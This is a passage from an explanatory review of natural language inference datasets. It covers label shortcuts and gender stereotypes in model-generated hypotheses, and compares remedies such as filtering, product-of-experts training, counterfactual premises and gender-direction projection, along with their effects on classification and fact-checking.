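| individual | entailment | 4,569 | 96% |
| individuals | entailment | 3,878 | 89% |
| his | neutral | 5,042 | 82% |
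| dress | contradiction | 1,537 | 80% |

"Person" occurs in nearly 9% of everything GPT-4 wrote, while SNLI's strongest cue of this kind, "Humans", occurs in only 128 hypotheses.

"His" is a cue for neutral, probably because GPT-4 often invented a companion or a purpose. "Friends", "to" and "for" are neutral cues too, and a phrase such as "with his friends" would include the pronoun. "Her" isn't among the ten most common neutral cues, but the published list doesn't show whether it is less strongly associated with neutral or just less frequent.

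"Dress" is a label cue, and it is also a gender cue because GPT-4 used it disproportionately in hypotheses that also contained "woman". It could lead a model that used only the hypothesis to answer contradiction more often for some descriptions of women. SNLI's "husband" and "wife" don't create this difference because both point to the same label. The "dress" cue still wouldn't link gender to an occupation in the premise.

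### Stereotypes in the models' hypotheses

To look for stereotypes, Proebsting and Poliak first used PMI to find words that occur together in a hypothesis, whatever its label. All the words in this table passed their significance test.

| Writer | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | baking, cookies, oven, shopping, mall, heels | suits, mowing, football, gym, skyscraper |
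| Llama 2 | makeup, nails, mirror, knitting, tea | shaving, golf, basketball, football |
| Mistral | baby, cradling, flower | boxing, fighting, sparring, basketball |

As in SNLI, women are generally linked to their looks, leisure and the home, and men to sport, work and fighting. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is even less realistic when they come from a model that reuses phrases. "Baking", "cookies" and "oven" could all come from one stock sentence about a woman baking cookies, so they may amount to one finding instead of three.

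The researchers then looked at each label separately, starting from a gender word in the caption. The next table lists the words that were in the top five and passed the test. It leaves out family words, restatements such as "ladies" and small words such as "a".

| Label | Captions about men | Captions about women |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | GPT-4: construction. Llama 2: construction, marching, parade. Mistral: fishermen, workers, job, military | none |
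| Neutral | All three: workers, soldiers. Llama 2 also: cowboys, complex | GPT-4: quilt |
| Contradiction | GPT-4: women, playground. Llama 2: celebrities, players, awards. Mistral: dressed | GPT-4: men, man, suits, suit. Llama 2: men, celebrities |

The clearest result is that all three models tended to guess that men were workers or soldiers. "Construction" appears under entailment, where the writer is supposed to restate the caption, so the word may reflect the photos more than the models. Some captions about men probably described hard hats or scaffolding.

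For women, "shopping", "party" and "beauty" appeared in some of the top-five lists for neutral or entailment, but didn't pass the test. Nor did the exceptions that Proebsting and Poliak point out: Llama 2 and Mistral linked "woman" with "scientist" and "women" with "sporting" and "athletes", and GPT-4 linked "woman" with "businesswoman". "Scientist" was an entailment word, so it may simply come from captions about women in laboratories.

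When the original caption was about women, the false captions often mentioned things associated with men. GPT-4's top words included "suits", "meeting" and "business", and Llama 2's included "football" and "competing", though only "suits" passed the test. Proebsting and Poliak say this "might demonstrate a gender bias". The pattern could also come from the old trick of swapping the gender word. If GPT-4 turned a caption about women into a false one about men, it may have added the suits to describe the men.

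Even so, the effect on training could be worse than with a plain swap. If the false caption is about men in suits at a business meeting, a model could learn that suits and business meetings, not just men, contradict women.

Race was much less prominent. The models used phrases such as "Asian woman" far less often than SNLI's workers did, even though both read captions from the same dataset. SNLI's workers had sometimes swapped one race or nationality for another in false captions, but no other race or nationality was among any model's top five contradiction words for "Asian". Proebsting and Poliak didn't investigate why. Most of the other words associated with race were again uninformative, and the words associated with age were mainly synonyms and opposites, such as "senior" for "elderly" and "young" for "old".

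### Why did the models repeat themselves?

Some of the give-away words came from the prompt's example about two dogs. "Outdoors", from the example's true caption, became an entailment cue in all three datasets, and "There" became one for GPT-4 and Mistral. "Sitting" and "couch", from its false caption, became contradiction cues for Mistral. Language models tend to copy features of the examples in their prompts, and this prompt included the same example twice, once in the instructions and again to demonstrate the output format. Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama 2's neutral cue "Someone" as copied, but the example has "Some puppies".

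Copying can't explain why "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's data, or why "sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's. A likely reason is that the models answered each request separately. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse a sentence, but a model that starts afresh with each caption has no record of the sentences it wrote for earlier ones. SNLI also had many writers with partly different habits, while each of these datasets had only one.

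Other cues probably come from the task itself, since the models used much the same strategies for each label as Gururangan and colleagues had found among SNLI's workers. The models may also have learned these strategies from SNLI during pretraining. The low word overlap shows that they didn't copy SNLI's sentences wholesale, but they could still have learned its style. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models couldn't write accurate true captions.

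The study used a single prompt, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's output considerably. It also deliberately left the output unfiltered, and all its models date from 2023. Proebsting and Poliak didn't train ordinary NLI models on the new data, so the study doesn't show whether training on it would lead to more stereotyped inferences than training on SNLI.

### Have newer models improved?

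The same cues appear in more recent model output. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for their 2026 test pairs under two sets of instructions. They then tested a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI.

| Hypotheses | Classifier's accuracy | Contradictions with a negation word |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI's own | 54.3% | not reported |
| New, in MNLI's style | 65.5% | 39% |
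| New, with instructions to avoid known cues | 41.9% | 0% |

As with GPT-4 and SNLI, a classifier trained on people's sentences did better on a model's imitation of them. The imitation was partly deliberate, since the prompt for the MNLI-style hypotheses included real MNLI pairs as examples. The last row shows that newer models can follow an instruction to avoid particular cues. However, both sets are small, and a classifier trained on MNLI can detect only the cues in MNLI, so it would miss any new ones that GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 introduced.

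*SEA-NLI*, which used GPT-5.2, found in a pilot that "might", "may", "perhaps" and "likely" were associated with the neutral label. The same pattern appeared in 2023 with Mistral, when 98% of its 3,815 hypotheses containing "may" were neutral. The final *SEA-NLI* prompt banned such hedges, along with simple negations in contradictions and words like "always" in neutral and contradiction hypotheses. It also required the three hypotheses for each premise to differ in length by at most four words.

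Nobody appears to have repeated the gender counts on NLI data from models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether their stereotypes have changed as well.

### Filtering the output

Another approach is to let a model write freely and discard the pairs that strengthen a cue. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write SNLI-style pairs. They filtered its output using the same z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues had applied to SNLI's words:

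1. Take the generated pairs one batch at a time.
2. Calculate z for each feature and label among the pairs accepted so far, and list the features with the highest z for each label.
3. Reject any new pair that has a feature on the list for its own label.
4. Repeat until no pairs are left.

The features included single words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT model. The filter rejected about 85% of the first generator's output. GPT-2 had learned SNLI's cues so thoroughly that adding its unfiltered output to SNLI would have strengthened those cues. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the generator further to avoid these features, and filtered again.

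They then trained BERT on several mixtures of the data. Training on filtered versions of both SNLI and the new pairs raised its accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs from 80.3% with the original data to 82.8%, but lowered its accuracy on the full test set from 90.5% to 88.1%. Adding the filtered new pairs to all of SNLI raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 81.8% with no loss on the full test set. These gains are modest, and the larger amount of training data may account for part of them.

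*SEA-NLI* used a stricter filter, which kept a pair only if two classifiers both got its label wrong. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs (2%) passed the first round. The other 98% did not necessarily contain artefacts, because one of the classifiers was a capable NLI model that read both sentences and could have worked out the label without relying on artefacts. Such a filter also tends to keep mislabelled pairs, so human checking is essential. The reviewers changed 8.9% of the labels.

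The filter also didn't remove every cue. In the unfiltered data, entailed hypotheses tended to be the longest, whereas in SNLI they tend to be the shortest. A rule that guessed labels from length alone had an F1 score of 51% on the unfiltered data. After filtering, it scored 39% on the normal part of the dataset but 54% on the hard part, where entailments were more common.

### Letting people choose the label

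In *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), a language model wrote both sentences before people chose the label, reversing the order used in SNLI.

The researchers began with MNLI pairs on which a model's predictions had varied during training. They showed GPT-3 five similar pairs with the same label and asked for another like them. An automatic filter kept the half most likely to be difficult. Two crowd workers then labelled each remaining pair, and could revise or discard it. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, and workers revised only 3.5% of them. In pilot tests, workers who revised more freely had often reintroduced the familiar artefacts.

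A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI when the labels were balanced and the datasets were cut to the same size. The cues are weaker in WANLI but haven't disappeared, perhaps because GPT-3 was imitating examples that shared a label. "Not" and "no" still predict a label, and so do some words with no obvious connection to one, such as "second" and "was".

RoBERTa-large also did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, which is nearly four times as large. On HANS, which tests whether models wrongly rely on word overlap, its accuracy was 89% with WANLI and 78% with MNLI.

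Other researchers have also found generated data useful. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) reports that generated pairs balanced for subject, length and label helped models handle unfamiliar subjects. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) found that generated pairs were often too simple. Replacing part of the SNLI training data with these pairs helped mainly on easier tests from outside SNLI, but asking for longer and more complex pairs also helped on hard tests.

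Having a model check its own labels is a poor substitute for human review. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote pairs that were meant to be neutral, then judged 41.4% of them to be entailments. It probably misjudged some pairs that were in fact neutral, since it recognised only 69% of the neutral pairs in a separate set with known labels.

None of these filters is designed to remove stereotypes. Liu and colleagues asked workers to discard offensive pairs, but warn that subtler biases may remain and that their accuracy tests might not detect them. Wu and colleagues' filter would catch "engineers" if the word were associated with one label. But if writers added "engineers" mainly to captions about men, and did so equally often under all three labels, the filter would leave those pairs in place.

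## What reduces the shortcut and the stereotyping?

Researchers can change how a model learns from the data instead of filtering the dataset. The best-known method for label cues is product-of-experts training, which uses a hypothesis-only model to help train the main model.

### How does product-of-experts training work?

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed the method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), and He, Zha and Wang published a closely related one the same year. It has four steps:

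1. Train a hypothesis-only model, then stop changing it.
2. For each training pair, multiply its probability for each label by the main model's probability for the same label, and rescale the three products so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the main model to raise the combined probability of the correct label.
4. After training, discard the hypothesis-only model and use the main model alone.

If p(y) is the main model's probability for label y and b(y) is the hypothesis-only model's, the combined probability is

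p_combined(y) = p(y) × b(y) / Σ p(k) × b(k)

where the sum runs over the three labels. The loss, which training tries to make small, is −log p_combined for the correct label.

Here is an invented example for the hypothesis "Nobody is in the pool", early in training, when the main model is still unsure.

| Label | Main model | Hypothesis-only model | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
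| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Contradiction | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.92 |

Each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus that label's probability. That probability is the main model's own in ordinary training and the combined probability in product-of-experts training.

| Premise | Correct label | Size of correction, ordinary training | Size of correction, product of experts |
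|---|---|---|---|
| A boy is swimming in the pool | Contradiction | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| The pool is empty | Entailment | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The hypothesis-only model already predicts the label of a typical pair, so the main model learns very little from those pairs and a lot from the exceptions, where "nobody" is associated with the wrong label and the right one can be determined only from the premise.

The disadvantage is that the model learns less from easy pairs, even though they are correct examples of inference. SNLI's ordinary test set has the same cues as its training data, so a model that stops using them will usually lose some accuracy there.

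### Recent versions

A simpler method, example reweighting, multiplies each pair's loss by 1 − b(correct label). In the example, the typical pair would get a weight of 0.10 and the exception 0.95.

*DBR* (2025) compares several of these methods with its own, which penalises a model if its answer changes a lot when likely shortcut words are masked. With BERT on MNLI, one version of this method raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 77.0% to 78.0% but lowered it on the full development set from 84.5% to 83.9%. Accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, rose more, from 62.4% to 67.4%, so the method helped more against that shortcut than against the hypothesis-only one.

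Mathew reports a product-of-experts experiment on SNLI, but the method is a form of reweighting. It divides each pair's loss by the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, raised to the power 1.5. The weight therefore doesn't depend on whether that model's guess is right. Both pairs about the pool would get the same low weight, although only the exception, where the guess is wrong, could teach the model to use the premise.

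Accuracy hardly changed, going from 89.3% to 89.1%, but the share of test pairs on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly when the hypothesis-only model was right, so its agreement rate would equal the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives two figures for that accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower is possible here. If the two models were right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same pairs, both would be right on at least 46.8%, so they couldn't agree on only 45.00%.

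With the lower figure, the standard model agreed with the hypothesis-only model about four points more often than a perfect model would, and the reweighted model about one point less often. The hypothesis-only model was too weak for this to be a good result. BERT can predict 72% of SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone, so a model that predicts only 45.8% has missed most of the cues, and the reweighting can't correct for those.

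Other details in the paper are unreliable. It lists a weight of 2.74 for a pair with a confidence of 0.38 and a weight of 0.27 for a pair with a confidence of 0.91. The first weight is about 10 times the second, but the paper's formula gives a ratio of 3.7. The graph used to support the choice of 1.5 as the exponent shows simulated results. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

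### Adversarial training and down-sampling

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues developed adversarial methods in 2018 and 2019. These methods add a second classifier, the discriminator, which predicts the label from the main model's internal representation of the hypothesis. The discriminator learns to predict the label more accurately, while the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis learns to make that prediction harder. If this works, the representation keeps the sentence's meaning but loses the label cues.

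*HypoNLI* tested this approach and down-sampling, which removes training pairs with strong cues. The cues were phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, such as "There … no". A test pair counted as easy if every cue in its hypothesis pointed to the right label, and hard if every cue pointed to a wrong label. The results below are for InferSent on SNLI.

| Training | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
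|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Down-sampling | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversarial, with extra weight based on the phrases | 82.2% | 86.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with weights that changed during training | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The last method reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs from 38.3 points to 10.9, but 19 points of that 27-point reduction came from doing worse on the easy pairs. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at inference. The adversarial method also requires a model that encodes the hypothesis separately from the premise, which BERT doesn't do.

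Down-sampling worked better with ESIM, a model that compares the two sentences word by word. After the researchers removed about a third of SNLI, ESIM's accuracy on the hard pairs was 70.9%, compared with 68.2% with all the data and 67.9% after removing the same number of pairs at random. The strictest version kept 4% of SNLI, and accuracy on the full test set fell to 65.3%, compared with 76.8% for a random 4%.

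Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting easy pairs could create new cues and remove useful examples. *HypoNLI* responds by targeting longer phrases such as "There are no" instead of the word "no", so that the model still sees "no" in other sentences. This limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, as the poor results of the strictest version show.

### Counterfactual premises written by a language model

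Another option is to add pairs in which the usual cue points to the wrong label. Román Jaimes selected SNLI pairs with phrases such as "nobody is" and had GPT-5 mini slightly change the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became false when the new premise put two boys on a trampoline indoors. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each new pair, and the pipeline kept only those that both approved.

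This produced 14,631 new training pairs. Román Jaimes combined them with their originals and with 29,262 other SNLI pairs, drawn at random again for each pass through the data. The test measured consistency, the percentage of cases in which a model correctly labelled both the original pair and its rewritten version.

| Further training of ELECTRA-small | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
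| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Rewritten pairs and their originals only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

A hypothesis-only model has a consistency of zero, since it must give both versions the same label. The large gain is therefore good evidence that the model learned to use the premise more. Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on SNLI.

However, GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises for both the training data and the test, using many of the same phrases, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how GPT-5 mini edits captions. Testing the model on counterfactuals written by people would help rule this out.

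The new pairs also leave some of the cue in place. "Nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment, which Román Jaimes describes as chance level, but it still never appears with neutral, the third label. A hypothesis-only model scored 49.3% on the test pairs, compared with 41.7% for always choosing the most common label.

The rewriting turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, but never created a neutral pair. If the original pairs were balanced, neutral pairs made up only a sixth of the originals and rewrites combined, and about a quarter of the full training mix. Román Jaimes didn't measure stereotyping, but a model trained on this mix may choose neutral less often, which could make its answers about nurses and drivers worse because neutral is always the right answer in the occupation tests.

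### Corrections without retraining

Researchers can't always retrain a large language model, but they can adjust its answers. Sun and colleagues tested four methods for doing this on their benchmark, in which five cues all favour entailment. One, batch calibration, estimates how strongly a model favours each label across many questions and corrects for it. Another, causal-guided active learning, looks for examples on which a cue misled the model, identifies what they have in common and uses those patterns to guide later answers.

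| Model | No correction | Best of the four methods | No correction, but three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.7% | 52.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 41.9% | 39.7% |

The best method added 1.6 to 7.7 points, but all three models still got at least 45% of the pairs wrong. For the two larger models, putting three ordinary MNLI pairs in the prompt helped more than any of the four methods.

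*Don't Learn, Ground* uses a text-to-image model to draw the premise and another model to compare the picture with the hypotheses. One version labels the hypothesis that best matches the picture as entailment, the worst match as contradiction and the remaining one as neutral. This version had a much smaller gap between easy and hard SNLI pairs than a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, but it was less accurate overall.

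On a separate set of 100 premises, it labelled 69% of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 39% to 47% for three methods that ranked the hypotheses by comparing text. But the ranking relies on SNLI having one hypothesis of each label for every premise, which isn't true of sentence pairs in general. When GPT-4 models were given the picture and chose the labels themselves, they labelled fewer than 40% of the neutral hypotheses correctly.

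The method seems especially unsuitable for sentences about occupations. "The accountant ate a bagel" doesn't specify the accountant's gender, but a picture will usually suggest one, so a hypothesis that should be neutral could look true or false. Drawing several pictures would help only if the image model drew both men and women.

### Removing the gender direction

Researchers who work on stereotyping have mostly changed how models represent gender. The simplest method is projection. It takes the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", scales it to length 1 to get a direction g, and removes the part of every word's embedding that lies along g:

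v′ = v − (v · g) g

Here v · g measures how far the embedding v points in the gender direction. The next table shows an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, in which the first number is the gender component.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mechanic | (0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| man | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| woman | (−0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

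"Mechanic" is no longer closer to "man" than "nurse" is along the gender direction, but "man" and "woman" have also become identical. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so "man" and "woman" usually still differ in other ways.

Dev and colleagues tried this at different points in their SNLI models. The table gives the fraction of occupation pairs that each model labelled neutral.

| Embedding | Where or when they removed the direction | Before | After |
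|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | All word embeddings | 0.394 | 0.519 |
| ELMo | All three layers | 0.391 | 0.419 |
| ELMo | First layer only | 0.391 | 0.502 |
| BERT | Input embeddings, during testing only | 0.397 | 0.371 |
| BERT | Input embeddings, during fine-tuning and testing | 0.397 | 0.526 |

The best version for each embedding changed accuracy on SNLI's test set by less than half a point. The gains were limited, though, since each model still gave the wrong answer to nearly half the pairs.

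BERT improved when the gender direction was removed from the start of fine-tuning, but got slightly worse when it was removed only at test time. During ordinary fine-tuning, BERT's later layers learn to work with inputs that include the gender direction, so removing it only at test time gives them inputs unlike any in their training. When it is absent from the start, the model has to learn the task without it.

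For ELMo, removing the direction from every layer worked barely better than removing a random direction (0.412). Its first layer represents each word the same way in every sentence, which may be why removing a single direction based on "he" and "she" worked there. The later layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence.

The size of BERT's improvement is uncertain. Removing the gender direction raised its score by 0.13, but removing random directions before fine-tuning lowered it by 0.10, a change almost as large. Fine-tuning the unchanged model several times would show how much the score varies between runs.

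### Projection deeper inside BERT

Dawkins and colleagues extended projection to BERT's internal layers. They fed the model pairs of sentences that differed only in gender and used the differences between its internal states to find one or two gender directions. Some versions of the method removed a direction completely, while others removed only part of it, with the amount depending on how much of the difference between the paired sentences the direction explained.

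They made 74 versions of the model. The next table shows the highest fairness score at each depth among the versions that kept acceptable accuracy on SNLI. The score is higher when the model gives more neutral answers and treats the male and female hypotheses more equally.

| Where they removed gender | Fairness score | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.04 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence representation | 0.12 | 84.6% |
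| Also the last layer | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| Also the second-to-last layer | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| Also the attention mechanism in that layer | 0.41 | 84.8% |

The best version answered neutral 80% of the time, up from 38%. It gave the male and female hypotheses different labels in 19% of cases, down from about 90%. This is a far larger change than Dev and colleagues achieved, although they used a larger set of occupation pairs.

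The second-to-last layer probably mattered because it was the first place where the projection changed the representations of individual words. By the final sentence representation, BERT has already combined the occupation and the gender word, so it may be too late to remove their association.

The model's high score may partly reflect a lucky choice of settings, because the reported version is the best of many. It also lost 5.2 points on SNLI, or about 500 more errors on the test set, so the projection damaged its general ability. A damaged model could answer neutral more often regardless of the sentences. The researchers could check this with similar pairs whose correct label isn't neutral, such as "The accountant ate a bagel" with "A person ate a bagel", which is an entailment. If the model also called many of those neutral, its improvement on the occupation pairs would be less impressive.

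### Swapping gender words in the training data

Sharma and colleagues instead changed the training data, adding copies of sentences about occupations and swapping the gender words in the copies. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the probabilities for "a male occupation" and "a female occupation".

| Model | Own dataset, before | Own dataset, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
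|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 43.0 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 30.0 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 27.2 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| BART, SNLI | 34.9 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| BERT, MNLI | 24.1 | 14.6 | 31.0 | 20.0 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21.9 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| BART, MNLI | 16.3 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 26.5 |

The gap shrank for both BERT models but grew for RoBERTa trained on SNLI and BART trained on MNLI. Across Sharma and colleagues' three measures, two training sets and two sources of premises, RoBERTa and BART improved in 12 of 24 comparisons and got worse in the other 12. These results don't support their claim that RoBERTa and BART improved slightly on most measures.

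Even BERT's clearest improvement is ambiguous. After training on the swapped MNLI data, its average gap fell by more than a third, but the share of premises for which it preferred the stereotyped gender rose from 70% to 72%. An invented example shows how both can happen. Positive numbers mean the model prefers "male".

| | Carpenter | Nurse | Average gap | Stereotyped preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
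| Before swapping | +30 | +10 | 20 | 50% |
| After swapping | +10 | −10 | 10 | 100% |

The swapping removed a general preference for "male" of 20 points. This halved the average gap, but the difference between the occupations is still 20 points, and the general preference no longer hides the stereotype about nurses. Something similar may have happened with BERT, which had a strong general preference for "male". Separate results for male and female occupations after the swapping would show whether it did.

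Swapped pairs can't remove associations that the model learned in pretraining unless they also train the model against those associations. For example, a pair that doesn't address whether nurses are women may not change the model's association of nurses with women.

### Can further pretraining help?

Another remedy is to continue a model's pretraining on different text before fine-tuning it. Felkner and colleagues tested this on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. They fine-tuned three versions of each of nine language models on MNLI: the original, one further trained on news about LGBTQ+ people, and one further trained on posts from the community on Twitter.

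Two scores measured bias in 18 further-trained versions of language models. The first, which compared the probabilities a model gave to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, fell for all 18. The NLI score, which counted how often a premise about an LGBTQ+ person made a derogatory hypothesis more likely to be an entailment, fell for only 10 and rose for the other eight. Training the large, cased version of BERT on news lowered the first score from 70.7% to 58.5% but raised the NLI score from 63.2% to 79.5%.

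These results don't concern occupations, and the NLI scores depended heavily on the formula. The results still agree with Dawkins and colleagues' finding that reducing stereotypes in a language model doesn't reliably reduce them in the NLI model built from it. A remedy therefore has to be tested on NLI after fine-tuning.

### Would a remedy for one problem help with the other?

Product-of-experts training with a hypothesis-only model can remove a general preference for "man" over "woman". But it may not remove a link between gender and occupation, because the hypothesis-only model does not take the premise as input. It gives "The man ate a bagel" the same probabilities whether the premise mentions a nurse or a driver.

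In an ideal case, the main model learns the pattern in the training data minus the hypothesis-only model's prediction. The next table shows this with invented log-odds of entailment against contradiction, where positive numbers favour entailment.

| Premise and hypothesis | Pattern in the data | Hypothesis-only prediction | What the main model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, man | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
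| Driver, woman | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Nurse, man | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Nurse, woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

In the data, the difference between "man" and "woman" is 3.0 for drivers and −1.0 for nurses, so the interaction is 4.0. After the correction, the differences are 2.0 and −2.0, and the interaction is still 4.0. The correction removes the model's general bias toward "man" but increases its bias toward "woman" for nurses.

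Real training won't match this ideal exactly, and the correction could still help indirectly by weakening label cues that made neutral less likely.

The same limitation applies to batch calibration, which adjusts each label's score by the same amount for every question in a batch. It could make a model less likely to choose entailment, but the adjustment would be the same for questions about nurses and questions about drivers.

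Adding counterfactual premises could reduce or increase stereotyping, depending on the edits. GPT-5 mini's instructions allowed it to change the subject of the premise, so it may sometimes have replaced a man with a woman to create a contradiction. Such pairs are correctly labeled, but they could strengthen a model's tendency to treat "man" and "woman" as contradictory, and the model may then apply that contrast to mechanics and nurses.

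Remedies for stereotyping probably do little to reduce the shortcut. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "outdoors" have no obvious connection with gender, so they should remain good label cues after projection or gender swapping. Even "man" and "woman" could remain cues after swapping if both are associated with the contradiction label.

We can't tell from the available experiments how much a remedy for one problem affects the other. Dev and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Dawkins and colleagues measured stereotyping and ordinary NLI accuracy, while Román Jaimes and Mathew measured the shortcut. Sun and colleagues came closest to studying both, but their hardest benchmark doesn't separate the effect of male-typed occupations from that of the other cues.

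A modified product of experts might reduce both the shortcut and the stereotyping. It would replace the hypothesis-only model with one that sees only the hypothesis and the occupation from the premise. That model's predictions could differ between nurses and drivers, so subtracting them could reduce the interaction between occupation and hypothesis as well as the label cues. This would address only associations in the NLI data, not those from pretraining. Dev and colleagues left open how to remove the bias that comes from SNLI, but suggested designing a loss function based on their occupation test.

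## What are the consequences where NLI models and data are used?

Outside research, people use NLI models mainly to sort texts into categories and to check claims against a source. Engineers also use NLI data to train other language models, and large language models now make similar inferences when prompted. Researchers have measured errors in several of these uses, but no published study appears to have followed a working NLI system and recorded harm to the people it affected. Much of what follows about harm is therefore inferred from test results.

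### Sorting texts into categories

An ordinary text classifier needs labelled examples of every category. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) avoids this by using an NLI model, with the text as the premise and each category turned into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". The text is assigned to the category if the model predicts entailment, but not if it predicts neutral or contradiction. The method is called "zero-shot" because the model needs no examples of the categories. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes this use on its page for a BART model trained on MNLI, and Microsoft's online model catalogue lists a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI for the same purpose.

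The hypothesis-only shortcut could make a text classifier built on an NLI model favour some categories whatever the text says. In SNLI, 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions. A model that learned this cue might be less likely to label "this text is about sleeping" as entailed, and a program sorting patients' messages could then miss some about insomnia. Users could check for this by running the classifier on many unrelated texts and seeing which categories it assigns too often or too rarely.

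Stereotyping would instead vary with the text. Suppose a text says that a nurse went home after a long shift, and a model gives entailment a probability of 0.12 for "this text is about a woman" and 0.04 for "this text is about a man" (the numbers are invented). A program that accepts only probabilities above 0.5 correctly rejects both statements, but one that must pick the likelier statement picks the first because of a weak association.

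Sharma and colleagues modelled their hypotheses about "a male occupation" and "a female occupation" on this method, so their results are the closest measured evidence. All six models preferred "male" more often for male-typed occupations than for female-typed ones, and a classifier choosing between those two categories would do the same.

Few people need to sort texts that way, though. A more likely use is sorting CVs or biographies by occupation. This reverses the usual occupation test, because the text gives the person's gender and the hypothesis names the job. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examined this task with Llama-3.1-8B, a prompted language model. When the researchers put different first names into the same biographies, the model identified the occupation more reliably if the name's perceived gender fit the stereotype. An NLI classifier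 might make the same kind of error, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Checking claims against a source

In fact verification, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The three labels, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", correspond roughly to entailment, contradiction and neutral. FEVER, a large dataset for this task, has its own version of the hypothesis-only shortcut. Earlier researchers found that classifiers given only FEVER's claims were competitive with those also given the evidence, as Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) recount in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*.

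Qiu and colleagues studied a related shortcut involving the evidence. When the right answer is "not enough information", a dataset's designers can pair the claim with a fixed message saying there is no evidence, an unrelated passage, or a related passage that doesn't settle the claim. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on scientific claims using one of these options at a time, then tested it on 54 human-checked examples of claims with related but insufficient evidence.

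| "Not enough information" examples in training | Answered correctly | Wrongly "supported" | Wrongly "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related passages found by a search program | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences from a cited document | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Random unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

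A model trained with the fixed message also got none of the 54 right, although it was perfect on test examples containing that message. Most of the measured errors in the last two rows would be harmful in fact-checking, because the model approved claims that the evidence didn't support. However, the test set is small, and the researchers included the fixed message as a deliberately bad example. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, handled such claims well from a prompt alone but failed after fine-tuning on the fixed message, so the training data caused the problem.

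Developers can use NLI models to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. The hypothesis-only shortcut could make such a checker too lenient towards vague statements and too strict with negated ones, because vagueness is a cue for entailment and negation is a cue for contradiction.

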